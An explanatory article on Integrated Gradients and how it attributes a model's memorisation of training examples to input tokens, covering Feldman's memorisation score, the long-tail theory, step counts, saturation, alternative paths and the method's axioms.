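# Integrated Gradients and its use to attribute memorisation to input tokens

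## What memorisation and attribution mean

Integrated Gradients explains a neural network's output by giving each part of the input, such as a word in a sentence or a pixel in an image, a number for how much it contributed to that output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method, which adds up gradients along a straight line from an uninformative input, called the baseline, to the real one. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (natural language processing; Zheng and Jiang, 2022) applied the same sum to the degree to which a model has memorised one of its training examples, dividing that degree among the words of the example or the patches of an image.

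A classifier might, for example, take a film review as input and output the probability that the review is positive. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents it in the model, so a review of N tokens becomes a table with N rows. The model calculates the probability by arithmetic from this table and its parameters, a much larger collection of numbers. Training consists of adjusting these parameters.

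The loss measures how wrong the model's output is for an example with a known label. For a classifier it is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right label, so the loss is about 0.05 when p is 0.95 and about 1.20 when p is 0.30. A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of several numbers moves slightly while the others stay fixed. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss. Memorisation attribution needs this gradient and also the gradient of the output with respect to the embeddings, which shows how the output responds to small changes in the input.

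### Two questions about one prediction

A model's prediction can be traced to parts of the input or to the training examples that shaped the model. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) defines feature attribution as assigning a score to every feature of the input, such as a token or a pixel, and data attribution as assigning a score to every example in the training set. The crudest method for either is to remove something and measure how much the output changes. For feature attribution, this can mean covering part of an image with a grey square and running the model once more. For data attribution, it means deleting a training example and retraining the model from scratch, which takes a whole training run for every example of interest.

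Feature attribution and data attribution each provide information that the other lacks. Bacha and George (2025) illustrate this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* with a photograph of a zebra. Feature attribution may pick out the stripes without showing whether the model learned stripes from zebras or from something else in the training set. Data attribution may return a particular training photograph without showing which region of it mattered. Bacha and George argue for studying the two together and call the combination training-feature attribution, which identifies particular regions of particular training images.

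Zheng and Jiang had studied a narrower version of this joint question. They looked at how a training example affects the model's prediction for that same example, and memorisation here means that effect.

### Memorisation as a difference between training runs

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the word a formal definition. Fix a training procedure and a dataset, and choose one example. Train on the full dataset many times over, since random starting values make each run come out a little differently, and count how often the finished model gives the chosen example its correct label. Then remove the example, train many times on the rest, and count again. The memorisation score is the difference:

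$$\text{mem} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{trained with the example}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{trained without it}]$$

If 95 models in 100 classify a review correctly after training on it, and 30 in 100 do so without having seen it, the score is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5, so this label counts as memorised. An easy review that 97 models in 100 classify correctly without having seen it can score at most 0.03. A review that most models get wrong even after training on it also scores low. If 10 in 100 get it right with training and 5 in 100 without, the score is 0.05. "Correct" means agreeing with the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. Mislabelled examples are therefore strong candidates for memorisation, because models trained on the rest of the data tend to predict a different label.

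In expectation, the average score equals the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data, so a model with 100% accuracy on the training data and 75% on new data has an average score of about 0.25. The probabilities in the definition are shares of training runs. Zheng and Jiang replaced them with the model's confidence and estimated the change with an influence function, a formula that avoids the retraining.

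With large language models, memorisation usually means instead that the model outputs a stretch of its training text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists several variants of this (exact, approximate, extractable with a suitable prompt) and classifies the with-and-without definition separately, as influence-based.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured verbatim recall in OLMo 2 32B, a language model with a public training corpus. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that corpus, and it reproduced the next 50 exactly for 0.74% of them. They ran the same test on 5,000 passages from entries dated after the training cutoff. Only one continuation matched, and that passage turned out to overlap with the training data. When the test required only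 ten matching tokens, the model matched 7.54% of the training passages, but the false positive rate on unseen text was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent recall needed no memory of the passage.

Repeated text can have a low with-and-without score even when a model recalls it easily. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the definition to language models, using the share of correctly predicted next tokens in place of the label. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents, and compared the models trained on a document with those trained without it. An announcement set in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-options notice, one of many near-copies that differed only in company and figures, scored 0.04, because removing one copy leaves the others in the training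 data. Yet language models recite such copied text most readily. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, had three open models generate text without a prompt and traced the output back to the training corpora. The long matches were mostly duplicated boilerplate such as licences, code and templates.

A model can thus recite a text whose memorisation score, in the with-and-without sense, is close to zero. A classifier can also memorise that a review is negative without being able to reproduce any of its words, and memorisation attribution concerns this memorisation of the label.

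### Why a model may need to memorise

Feldman argued that for much real data a model cannot generalise well, meaning perform well on new data, without memorisation, although machine-learning courses tend to present the two as opposites. In his argument, known as the long-tail theory, a class such as pictures of birds contains many subgroups that differ by species, angle and background. A few subgroups are common and a great many are rare, so a training set will contain some of them exactly once. If a model cannot do well on a subgroup before it has seen a member, its accuracy on a once-seen subgroup depends on whether it memorises the label of that one example.

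Memorising an example helps a model on new inputs if the example's subgroup makes up around 1/n of all data, because more members of that subgroup will appear among those inputs. Memorising an outlier doesn't help. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so a model has to memorise the outliers too if it is to memorise the useful rare examples.

Feldman also worked out the cost of not memorising. In the simplest version of the model, with correct labels throughout,

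$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{best achievable error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong})$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here α is the frequency of a subgroup, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup seen exactly once in n draws. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subgroup, so a learner that got all of those subgroups wrong would have about 0.47 × 0.17 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, of extra error. Feldman gives about 7 points for a learner that does not fit these examples, presumably because a blind guess among ten classes is right one time in ten. This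 is a large increase, since the best achievable error in this setting is about 15%.

The result assumes that a model can learn about a subgroup only from examples in that subgroup. If a model can infer a rare bird's label from common birds, it does not need to memorise. How often real data match the theory is an empirical question.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested it on images. Computing scores directly from the definition would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples, so they trained models on random 70% subsets instead. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet (about 1.3 million labelled photographs) and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Each image was missing from roughly 30% of the subsets, so they could use each dataset's models to score every image in it.

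About 32% of the ImageNet training images scored 0.3 or more. On inspection, the high-scoring images were a mixture of atypical pictures, ambiguous ones and labelling errors. Training without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing an equally large random set. The difference is in the expected direction but modest, and it doesn't establish whether memorising one picture helps the model classify similar ones.

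Feldman and Zhang (2020) searched for pairs of a training image with a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and a test image of the same class whose chance of correct classification rose by at least 0.15 when the training image was present. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and only 35 in MNIST, where the digits vary little. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended on a single training image, as one would expect if the memorised images were the only training examples of their kind.

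On CIFAR-100 they then retrained without the training images from the pairs. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. Some of that fall was expected, because they had picked those test images for their sensitivity. The drop across the whole test set is more informative. It was 2.54 points, and 2.38 of those came from the affected images, which make up under 9% of the set. The strongest pairs, with an influence above 0.4, were nearly always near-duplicates or shots from one series, so it is unsurprising that memorising one image helps with the other. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those were similar-looking pictures from different sources.

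Feldman and Zhang also found that little of the memorisation occurs in the network's last layer. When they retrained only the last layer of a trained network on the subsets, 38 CIFAR-100 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

Zheng and Jiang later found on three text tasks that removing the most memorised examples also hurts performance more than removing random ones. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) accepts both studies as support for the theory but says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the original theory by proposing that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

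The evidence that fits the theory least well comes from *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026). They assigned a random label to every training image and measured memorisation by how well a small added prediction head could recover those labels from the network's internal representation, which is a different measure from Feldman's. They then penalised the network when the labels could be recovered. Test accuracy fell on CIFAR-100, and on a version of ImageNet where many classes have few images, the network could no longer predict the rare classes. Both results fit the theory. On full ImageNet, however, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%.

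Their explanation is that shared features are enough when examples are plentiful, and the penalty helped only when they trained on a large fraction of ImageNet. This is compatible with Feldman's view that the benefit of memorisation depends on how thinly the data cover the subgroups. The penalty also pushed some memorisation into earlier layers, and when they penalised every layer, the gain in accuracy disappeared. These results suggest that the benefit of memorisation varies with the dataset and that a high score alone does not make an example useful, but they do not establish that ImageNet models can do without memorising.

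All these scores are for whole examples. People can often guess what is odd about a photograph by looking at it, but this is harder with text. The negative review that Zheng and Jiang's model memorised most strongly opens with "Starts out with tremendous promise" and then complains about screenwriting clichés. Another negative review, which reads in full "A mess", has a score of zero. The rest of the training set was enough for the model to classify the short review but was a poor guide to the long one, so the model had to memorise the long one's label. The score doesn't show which words in the long review made this necessary.

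## Computing Integrated Gradients for a prediction

A gradient taken only at the input can miss a feature that plainly matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, a standard component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises in step with x until x = 1, and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must account for the whole rise because it is the only input. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, because small changes to x don't affect the output there. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common quick method, also gives 2 × 0 = 0.

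Activations in trained networks flatten out in a similar way. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an earlier paper by the inventors of Integrated Gradients, dimmed 30 ImageNet photographs towards black and compared the network's internal activations with those for the original images. In the deepest layer, the activations were almost identical (a cosine distance under 0.01) above 60% of the original intensity.

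### The integral and its approximation

Integrated Gradients uses the gradients at all points between the baseline and the input. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of the i-th number in the input is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The variable α marks the position on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The point x′ + α(x − x′) is the baseline when α is 0, the input when α is 1, and an even blend of the two when α is 0.5. The fraction inside the integral is the gradient of the output with respect to the i-th number at that point, and the integral averages this gradient over the line. The attribution is this average multiplied by the factor in front, which is the change in the i-th number from baseline to input.

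In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line, where x is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so a program replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced points, known as a Riemann sum:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

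This version takes the gradient at the right-hand end of each step. With 10 steps in the example, the points are 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first four points and 0 at the other six, including x = 1, where the slope is undefined and software uses 0 by convention. The result is therefore 2 × 4/10 = 0.8. With 100 steps, 49 points lie below 1 and the result is 2 × 49/100 = 0.98.

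Potts (2022) runs the same example in a Stanford course notebook with 50 steps, taking the gradient at the left-hand end of each step, and gets exactly 1. That result depends on where the bend falls relative to the steps, and 11 steps would give 1.09. The notebook's interpolation line also has a misplaced bracket and is correct only for a baseline of zero, so it needs fixing before it is reused for text.

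*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper bound for the error of a left-endpoint sum. Writing g(α) for the gradient at position α,

$$|\text{error}| \lesssim \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |g'(\alpha_i)|\,(\alpha_{i+1} - \alpha_i)^2$$

Using ten times as many equal steps reduces this bound to about a tenth. The error in the ReLU example shrinks at the same rate, from 0.2 to 0.02. The bound is largest where the gradient changes quickly, so the paper's method, RiemannOpt, places the sample points to minimise the bound.

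### The procedure for text

For text, the formula applies to every number in the table of embeddings. The calculation has seven steps.

1. **Choose one output number to explain.** A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Either can serve as F, and they give different attributions.
2. **Build the baseline embeddings.** The baseline table has the same number of rows as the input, with an uninformative vector, such as the embedding of [MASK] or all zeros, in place of each token. A token that is the same in both tables will score zero.
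3. **Interpolate.** For k = 1 to m, compute the table x′ + (k/m)(x − x′). All the tokens move together.
4. **Average the gradients.** Run the model on each of the m tables, compute the gradient of the chosen output with respect to every number in the table, and average over the m results.
5. **Multiply by the difference.** Multiply each average gradient by the input embedding minus the baseline embedding at the same place.
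6. **Sum over the embedding dimensions.** This leaves one signed number per token.
7. **Check the total.** The token scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′).

For step 6, suppose an embedding had only three dimensions. If a token's differences from the baseline are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and its average gradients are 1.5, −0.4 and −1.0, the products are 0.30, 0.20 and −0.10. They sum to a score of 0.40, which is positive, so the token raised the output.

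For a language model, the chosen output can be the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) had two Phi-3 models classify prompts as coming from an evaluation or from real deployment, and applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of "Evaluation" minus the logit of "Deployment". A positive score means that the token pushed the model towards "Evaluation".

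Published implementations often depart from these steps, and some departures make the last check impossible. The evaluation-awareness study multiplied the average gradients by the original embeddings rather than by their difference from the baseline, which matches the formula only when the baseline is zero. It also set the gradients of its instruction text to zero, so the scores of the remaining tokens need not add up to the full change. Potts subtracts the mean score and rescales before displaying the results, so the displayed scores always sum to zero and a token that slightly raised the output can appear with a minus sign. Doing the check before rescaling is safer.

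### How many steps

The scores should add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds exactly for the integral but only approximately for the sum used to estimate it. For example, if the output is 3.0 at the input and 0.5 at the baseline, the scores should total 2.5, so a total of 2.4 is off by 4%. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, and advises adding steps when the totals disagree. It used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation system.

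*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error of the summed integral. A small gap is therefore evidence of accurate arithmetic, but it does not show whether the baseline or the path was a sensible choice. The gap also measures only the error in the total, so it is zero if one token's score is 0.2 too high and another's is 0.2 too low.

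A second check guards against this. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, computes the attributions with m steps and again with 2m, then measures the correlation between the two sets. If doubling the steps leaves the individual scores almost unchanged, the sum has probably converged.

Adding steps can shrink the gap without much improving the ranking of the words. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, applied Integrated Gradients to BERT, a 2018 language model, on short film-review sentences from the SST2 dataset. Going from 50 to 250 steps reduced the gap from 0.304 to 0.055. Enguehard also masked the top-scoring 20% of words in each sentence and measured the change in the log-probability of the predicted class. A more negative change means that the method found words that mattered more to the prediction. This log-odds score changed only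 from −0.981 to −0.999 with the extra steps.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) gives 20 to 1,000 steps as the reference range for Transformers. Larger models seem to need the upper part of that range. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The gap levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. Qwen converged more slowly and less steadily, so the paper used 1,000 steps for it.

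*XU-RS* (2026) varied the number of points within one experiment, using 512 for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 points, 28% of what 2,048 throughout would have required. Other recent work uses far fewer. The evaluation-awareness study used 50 steps, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) used 64 to explain a single attention weight, a much smaller calculation than a whole forward pass. Given the results for 7-billion-parameter models, 50 steps through a complete language model should not be considered enough until someone has checked the total.

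Each step requires one forward and one backward pass. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) timed these at 0.069 and 0.027 seconds for a translation prompt on one graphics card, so 500 steps in sequence would take about 48 seconds. Because the points on a straight line are known in advance, a program can process many of them in parallel.

### Saturation and noise along the path

Averaging over the path was meant to capture the stretch where the output changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, tested whether it does, using 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three image classifiers. They split each path at the point where the logit had made 90% of its total rise. In Inception-v3, this point came at α = 0.28 on average, so the output hardly changed over nearly three quarters of the path. The attributions from this saturated stretch were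 still about 2.5 times as large, in overall magnitude, as those from the rest of the path. For the other two networks, the ratio was between 1.7 and 1.8.

This is consistent with completeness. The attributions from the saturated stretch must add up to only 10% of the rise, but individual pixels can have large scores of opposite sign that nearly cancel. For example, two pixels with scores of +3.0 and −2.9 add only 0.1 to the total but dominate the picture.

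In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues examined where these scores come from. At a typical point on the path, the full gradient was about ten times as large as its component along the path, which is the only part that changes the output as α increases. They found that gradients at different points on the path are correlated, so the rest of the gradient accumulates instead of averaging out and shows up as noise on pixels outside the object.

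The simplest fix is to discard the saturated part of the path, which Miglani and colleagues call Split IG. This loses some completeness. With a 90% threshold, for example, the scores add up to 90% of the change in output. They tested the method by removing the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels and comparing the effects. A larger difference means a better ranking, and the difference rose from 0.249 to 0.284 for Inception-v3, with smaller gains for the other two networks. They advise users to plot the output along the path, which needs no extra runs of the model.

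Explaining the probability instead of the logit can also dampen saturated gradients. Ignoring the terms from other classes, softmax multiplies the logit's gradient by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. But if the probability levels off at 0.6, the factor is 0.24, so the saturated part keeps almost all of its weight.

### Changing the path

The straight line is one choice among many. Let γ(α) be any smooth path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The general formula is

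$$\text{PathIG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i(\alpha)}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The second factor is the rate at which the i-th feature changes along the path, so a feature receives attribution only while it is changing. The total attribution is the same for every path, but how it is divided among the features depends on the path. For F = x₁ × x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight path gives each feature 0.5. If x₁ instead goes from 0 to 1 before x₂ changes, the product stays at 0 until x₂ starts to change, so x₂ receives the full attribution of 1.

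Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, uses the gradients along the way to choose the path. At each step it takes the features that have not yet reached their final values, selects the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients, and moves only those towards the input. Features with large gradients are moved later, so they do not collect attribution while the path crosses an irregular region. The path can end up far from the straight line, at inputs unlike anything in the training data, so Kapishnikov and colleagues allow anchors, which are points on the line that the path has to pass through. More anchors keep the path closer to the line but increase the chance of encountering the noisy gradients again.

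Guided IG's scores still sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, and in the paper's image experiments it beat the alternatives in almost every comparison. But each point on the path depends on the gradients at the previous one, so the steps for a single input cannot run in parallel. Two other methods take a similar approach to saturation. *Integrated Decision Gradients* concentrates on the region where the output changes, and *IG2* (2024) constructs both the path and the baseline from gradients.

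### Points that match no word

The point half-way between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph, but the point half-way between the embeddings of "good" and [MASK] usually doesn't correspond to any token. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) argued that gradients at such points are unreliable because the model learned to process only the embeddings of actual tokens.

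This method builds its path from points near real words. Starting from the input word, it picks an anchor word from the nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It then adjusts every dimension of the anchor that does not lie between the input word and the baseline, uses the adjusted point as the next point on the path, and repeats from the anchor. The adjustment keeps each dimension moving in one direction, which the method's version of the sum requires, but it also means that the points do not coincide with words. Across three models and three review datasets, the method beat ordinary Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings.

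The hops can be very uneven. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) first places equally spaced points on the straight line, then chooses an anchor word near each point and makes the same adjustment. Its median completeness gap is between 15% and 31%, compared with between 30% and 110% for the earlier path. This is still several times the straight line's usual 5%, and the word search makes the method slower than the other two.

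Sinha Roy and Kundu's tests also unfairly favour their new path. On SST2 with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they report a log-odds score of −1.65, against −0.95 for ordinary Integrated Gradients (lower is better). The −0.95 matches Sanyal and Ren's result with a baseline of padding tokens, whereas Sinha Roy and Kundu used [MASK] for their own method. Enguehard ran ordinary Integrated Gradients with [MASK] on the same model and dataset and got −1.96. Comparisons across papers are rough, since details of the masking may differ. But Enguehard also compared the straight line directly with Sanyal and Ren's path, using [MASK] for both, and the straight line had the better log-odds score in all nine settings. Much of the apparent gain from discretised paths therefore seems to come from giving ordinary Integrated Gradients a poor baseline.

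Even if a path passes only through real words, those words may not form a real sentence. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) makes the same point about genetic data, where snapping each coordinate to a valid value still produces a combination nobody has observed. For text, Enguehard moves one word at a time and leaves the others unchanged. With BERT on SST2, this improved the log-odds score from −0.98 to −1.19, but it requires a separate integral for every word.

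The word scores can be computed without the integral. Enguehard notes that the scores within one word add up to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. Apart from the final rescaling, a word's exact score is therefore the effect of masking it, which can be computed with one extra run of the model and no gradients. This makes the method's good results on tests that mask words less surprising.

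### The straight path in large language models

The most critical evidence comes from *Jacobian Scopes*, which applies Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline to six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Near the baseline, at α of about 0.01, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens. The paper attributes this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to attend to the earliest positions whatever they contain. In one example, the early tokens received enough attribution to obscure "Columbia", the word that mattered for the prediction.

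The paper then compared Integrated Gradients with the quicker method of multiplying a single gradient by the input. It removed the tokens each method ranked highest by setting their embeddings to zero, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Across twelve model-task combinations, Integrated Gradients did clearly worse in six, about equally well in five, and better in one, a translation task with Gemma-3 4B. When padding replaced the zeros, Integrated Gradients lost its advantage on that task and did worse only on the Llama models.

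These comparisons used 20 steps, far fewer than the 500 that a larger Llama model needed elsewhere, so some of the shortfall may be numerical error. But more steps might not help, because a finer sum also includes more points close to the baseline, where the sinks are strongest. The paper also scored each token by the length of its attribution vector, which discards the sign.

Other results are more favourable. *GrAInS* (2025) compared three ways of finding influential tokens for steering language models and vision-language models: plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients. It found Integrated Gradients the most reliable.

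*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) suggests that the training method matters. Its model learned by filling in masked tokens at every position, so [MASK] is a familiar input and a more meaningful baseline. The paper describes the path from [MASK] to a token as running through states seen in training, but this is true only of the two endpoints. The points between them are blends of the two embeddings. Masking during training gives the model either a token or [MASK], so these blends may be as unfamiliar to it as to any other model.

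## What the axioms guarantee

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced Integrated Gradients and justified it with axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. Satisfying them rules out some faults in the method. The researchers relied on axioms because every experiment they could think of mixed up faults in the attribution method with faults in the model and in the altered data. For example, the usual experiment changes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the output falls, but the output may fall only because the changed image looks unlike anything in the training data.

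### The six axioms

In the table, Aᵢ(F) is the score that a method gives to feature i of the input x for the model F. A feature here is one number in the input. The axioms assume that a baseline x′ has already been chosen and don't help with that choice.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature has a non-zero score. | x and x′ differ only in i, F(x) ≠ F(x′) ⇒ Aᵢ(F) ≠ 0 | The gradient of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 is 0, although the output rose from 0 to 1. |
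| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores zero. | ∂F/∂xᵢ = 0 everywhere ⇒ Aᵢ(F) = 0 | Dividing the change in output equally among all features gives irrelevant ones a share. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same scores. | F(z) = G(z) for all z ⇒ Aᵢ(F) = Aᵢ(G) | DeepLIFT, on the two networks described below. |
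| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the scores. | Aᵢ(aF + bG) = aAᵢ(F) + bAᵢ(G) | The absolute gradient is 1 for F = x and 1 for G = −x, but 0 for F + G. |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output. | Σᵢ Aᵢ(F) = F(x) − F(x′) | Gradient times input totals 0 in the first example, where the output rose by 1. |
| Symmetry preservation | Interchangeable features have equal scores if their values match in the input and in the baseline. | Swapping i and j never changes F, xᵢ = xⱼ, x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ(F) = Aⱼ(F) | For x₁ × x₂, moving x₁ from 0 to 1 before x₂ gives scores of 0 and 1. |

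Linearity means that if the chosen output is one logit minus another, each token's score is its score for the first logit minus its score for the second.

### Two networks for one function

Implementation invariance looks hard to break, but two well-known methods break it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation start from the output and pass credit back through the network layer by layer. Where backpropagation would use the slope of a unit at one point, DeepLIFT uses the change in the unit's output since the baseline divided by the change in its input. The 2017 paper tests both methods on these networks:

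$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

If x₁ is below 1, both output 0. Otherwise both output ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), so they are the same function. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1.

In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves each input's contribution to the sum, from 3 to 1.5 for x₁ and from −1 to −0.5 for x₂. In g, the sum and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the contributions stay at 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. DeepLIFT thus gives f and g different scores, (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1), although they are the same function. According to the paper, layer-wise relevance propagation also gives them different scores.

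Integrated Gradients follows the points (3α, α). The output is 0 until α reaches 0.5, and from there the gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The scores are therefore 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. They are the same for both networks because a function's gradient doesn't depend on how the function is written. This matters in practice because networks often have more parameters than they need, and two training runs can reach the same function with different parameter values.

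Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, also violate sensitivity (a) on the network f. With x₁ at 3, the output falls from 2 to 0 as x₂ rises from 0 to 2, but both methods give x₂ a score of zero because they discard negative signals on the way back through a ReLU.

### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the integral of a function's slope equals the function's total change. Let h(α) be the model's output at position α on the straight line:

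$$h(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$$

As α increases, every feature moves at its own constant speed, xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The chain rule gives the slope of h as the sum of these speeds, each multiplied by the gradient for that feature:

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the features' Integrated Gradients scores. The same argument holds for any other path from baseline to input, except that the features may change at varying rates along it.

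The 2017 paper assumed that F is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this assumption is too weak. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Integrating the slope therefore gives 0 instead of the actual rise of 1.

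They replaced the assumption with two conditions. The first is that F is Lipschitz continuous, meaning a fixed number limits how steep it can get. Networks of matrix multiplications and ReLUs satisfy this. The second is that F is differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. Any function that meets both conditions can replace the model's output, but a memorisation score does not necessarily meet them.

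The second condition can fail for very simple functions. Take max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The whole path lies along the crease x₁ = x₂, where the gradient doesn't exist. Software still returns an answer, but it depends on how the function is written. If the slope of ReLU at zero is set to 0, writing the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Writing it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ reverses the scores. The total is correct in both cases, but the scores violate symmetry and implementation invariance. A path between two real embeddings is unlikely to run along a crease for long, so this problem mostly affects hand-made examples.

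The 2017 paper also treats sensitivity (a) as a consequence of completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, accept this for Integrated Gradients, where unchanged features score zero, so if only one feature changes, it must receive the whole difference in output. This isn't true of attribution methods in general. For example, a method that always attributes the whole difference to the last feature is complete, but it violates sensitivity (a) when only the first feature has changed.

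### The uniqueness argument and its debt to economics

Many methods satisfy some of the axioms, so the 2017 argument for Integrated Gradients narrows the options in two steps. The first comes from cost sharing, where F gives the cost of a project as a function of each participant's demand, and the participants have to divide that cost. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proposed increasing all demands in proportion from zero and charging each participant the marginal cost of their own demand along the way. This is the Integrated Gradients formula with a baseline of zero.

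Eric Friedman proved a theorem in 2004 about which cost-sharing methods satisfy completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b). The 2017 paper relies on it to claim that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy these three axioms and implementation invariance.

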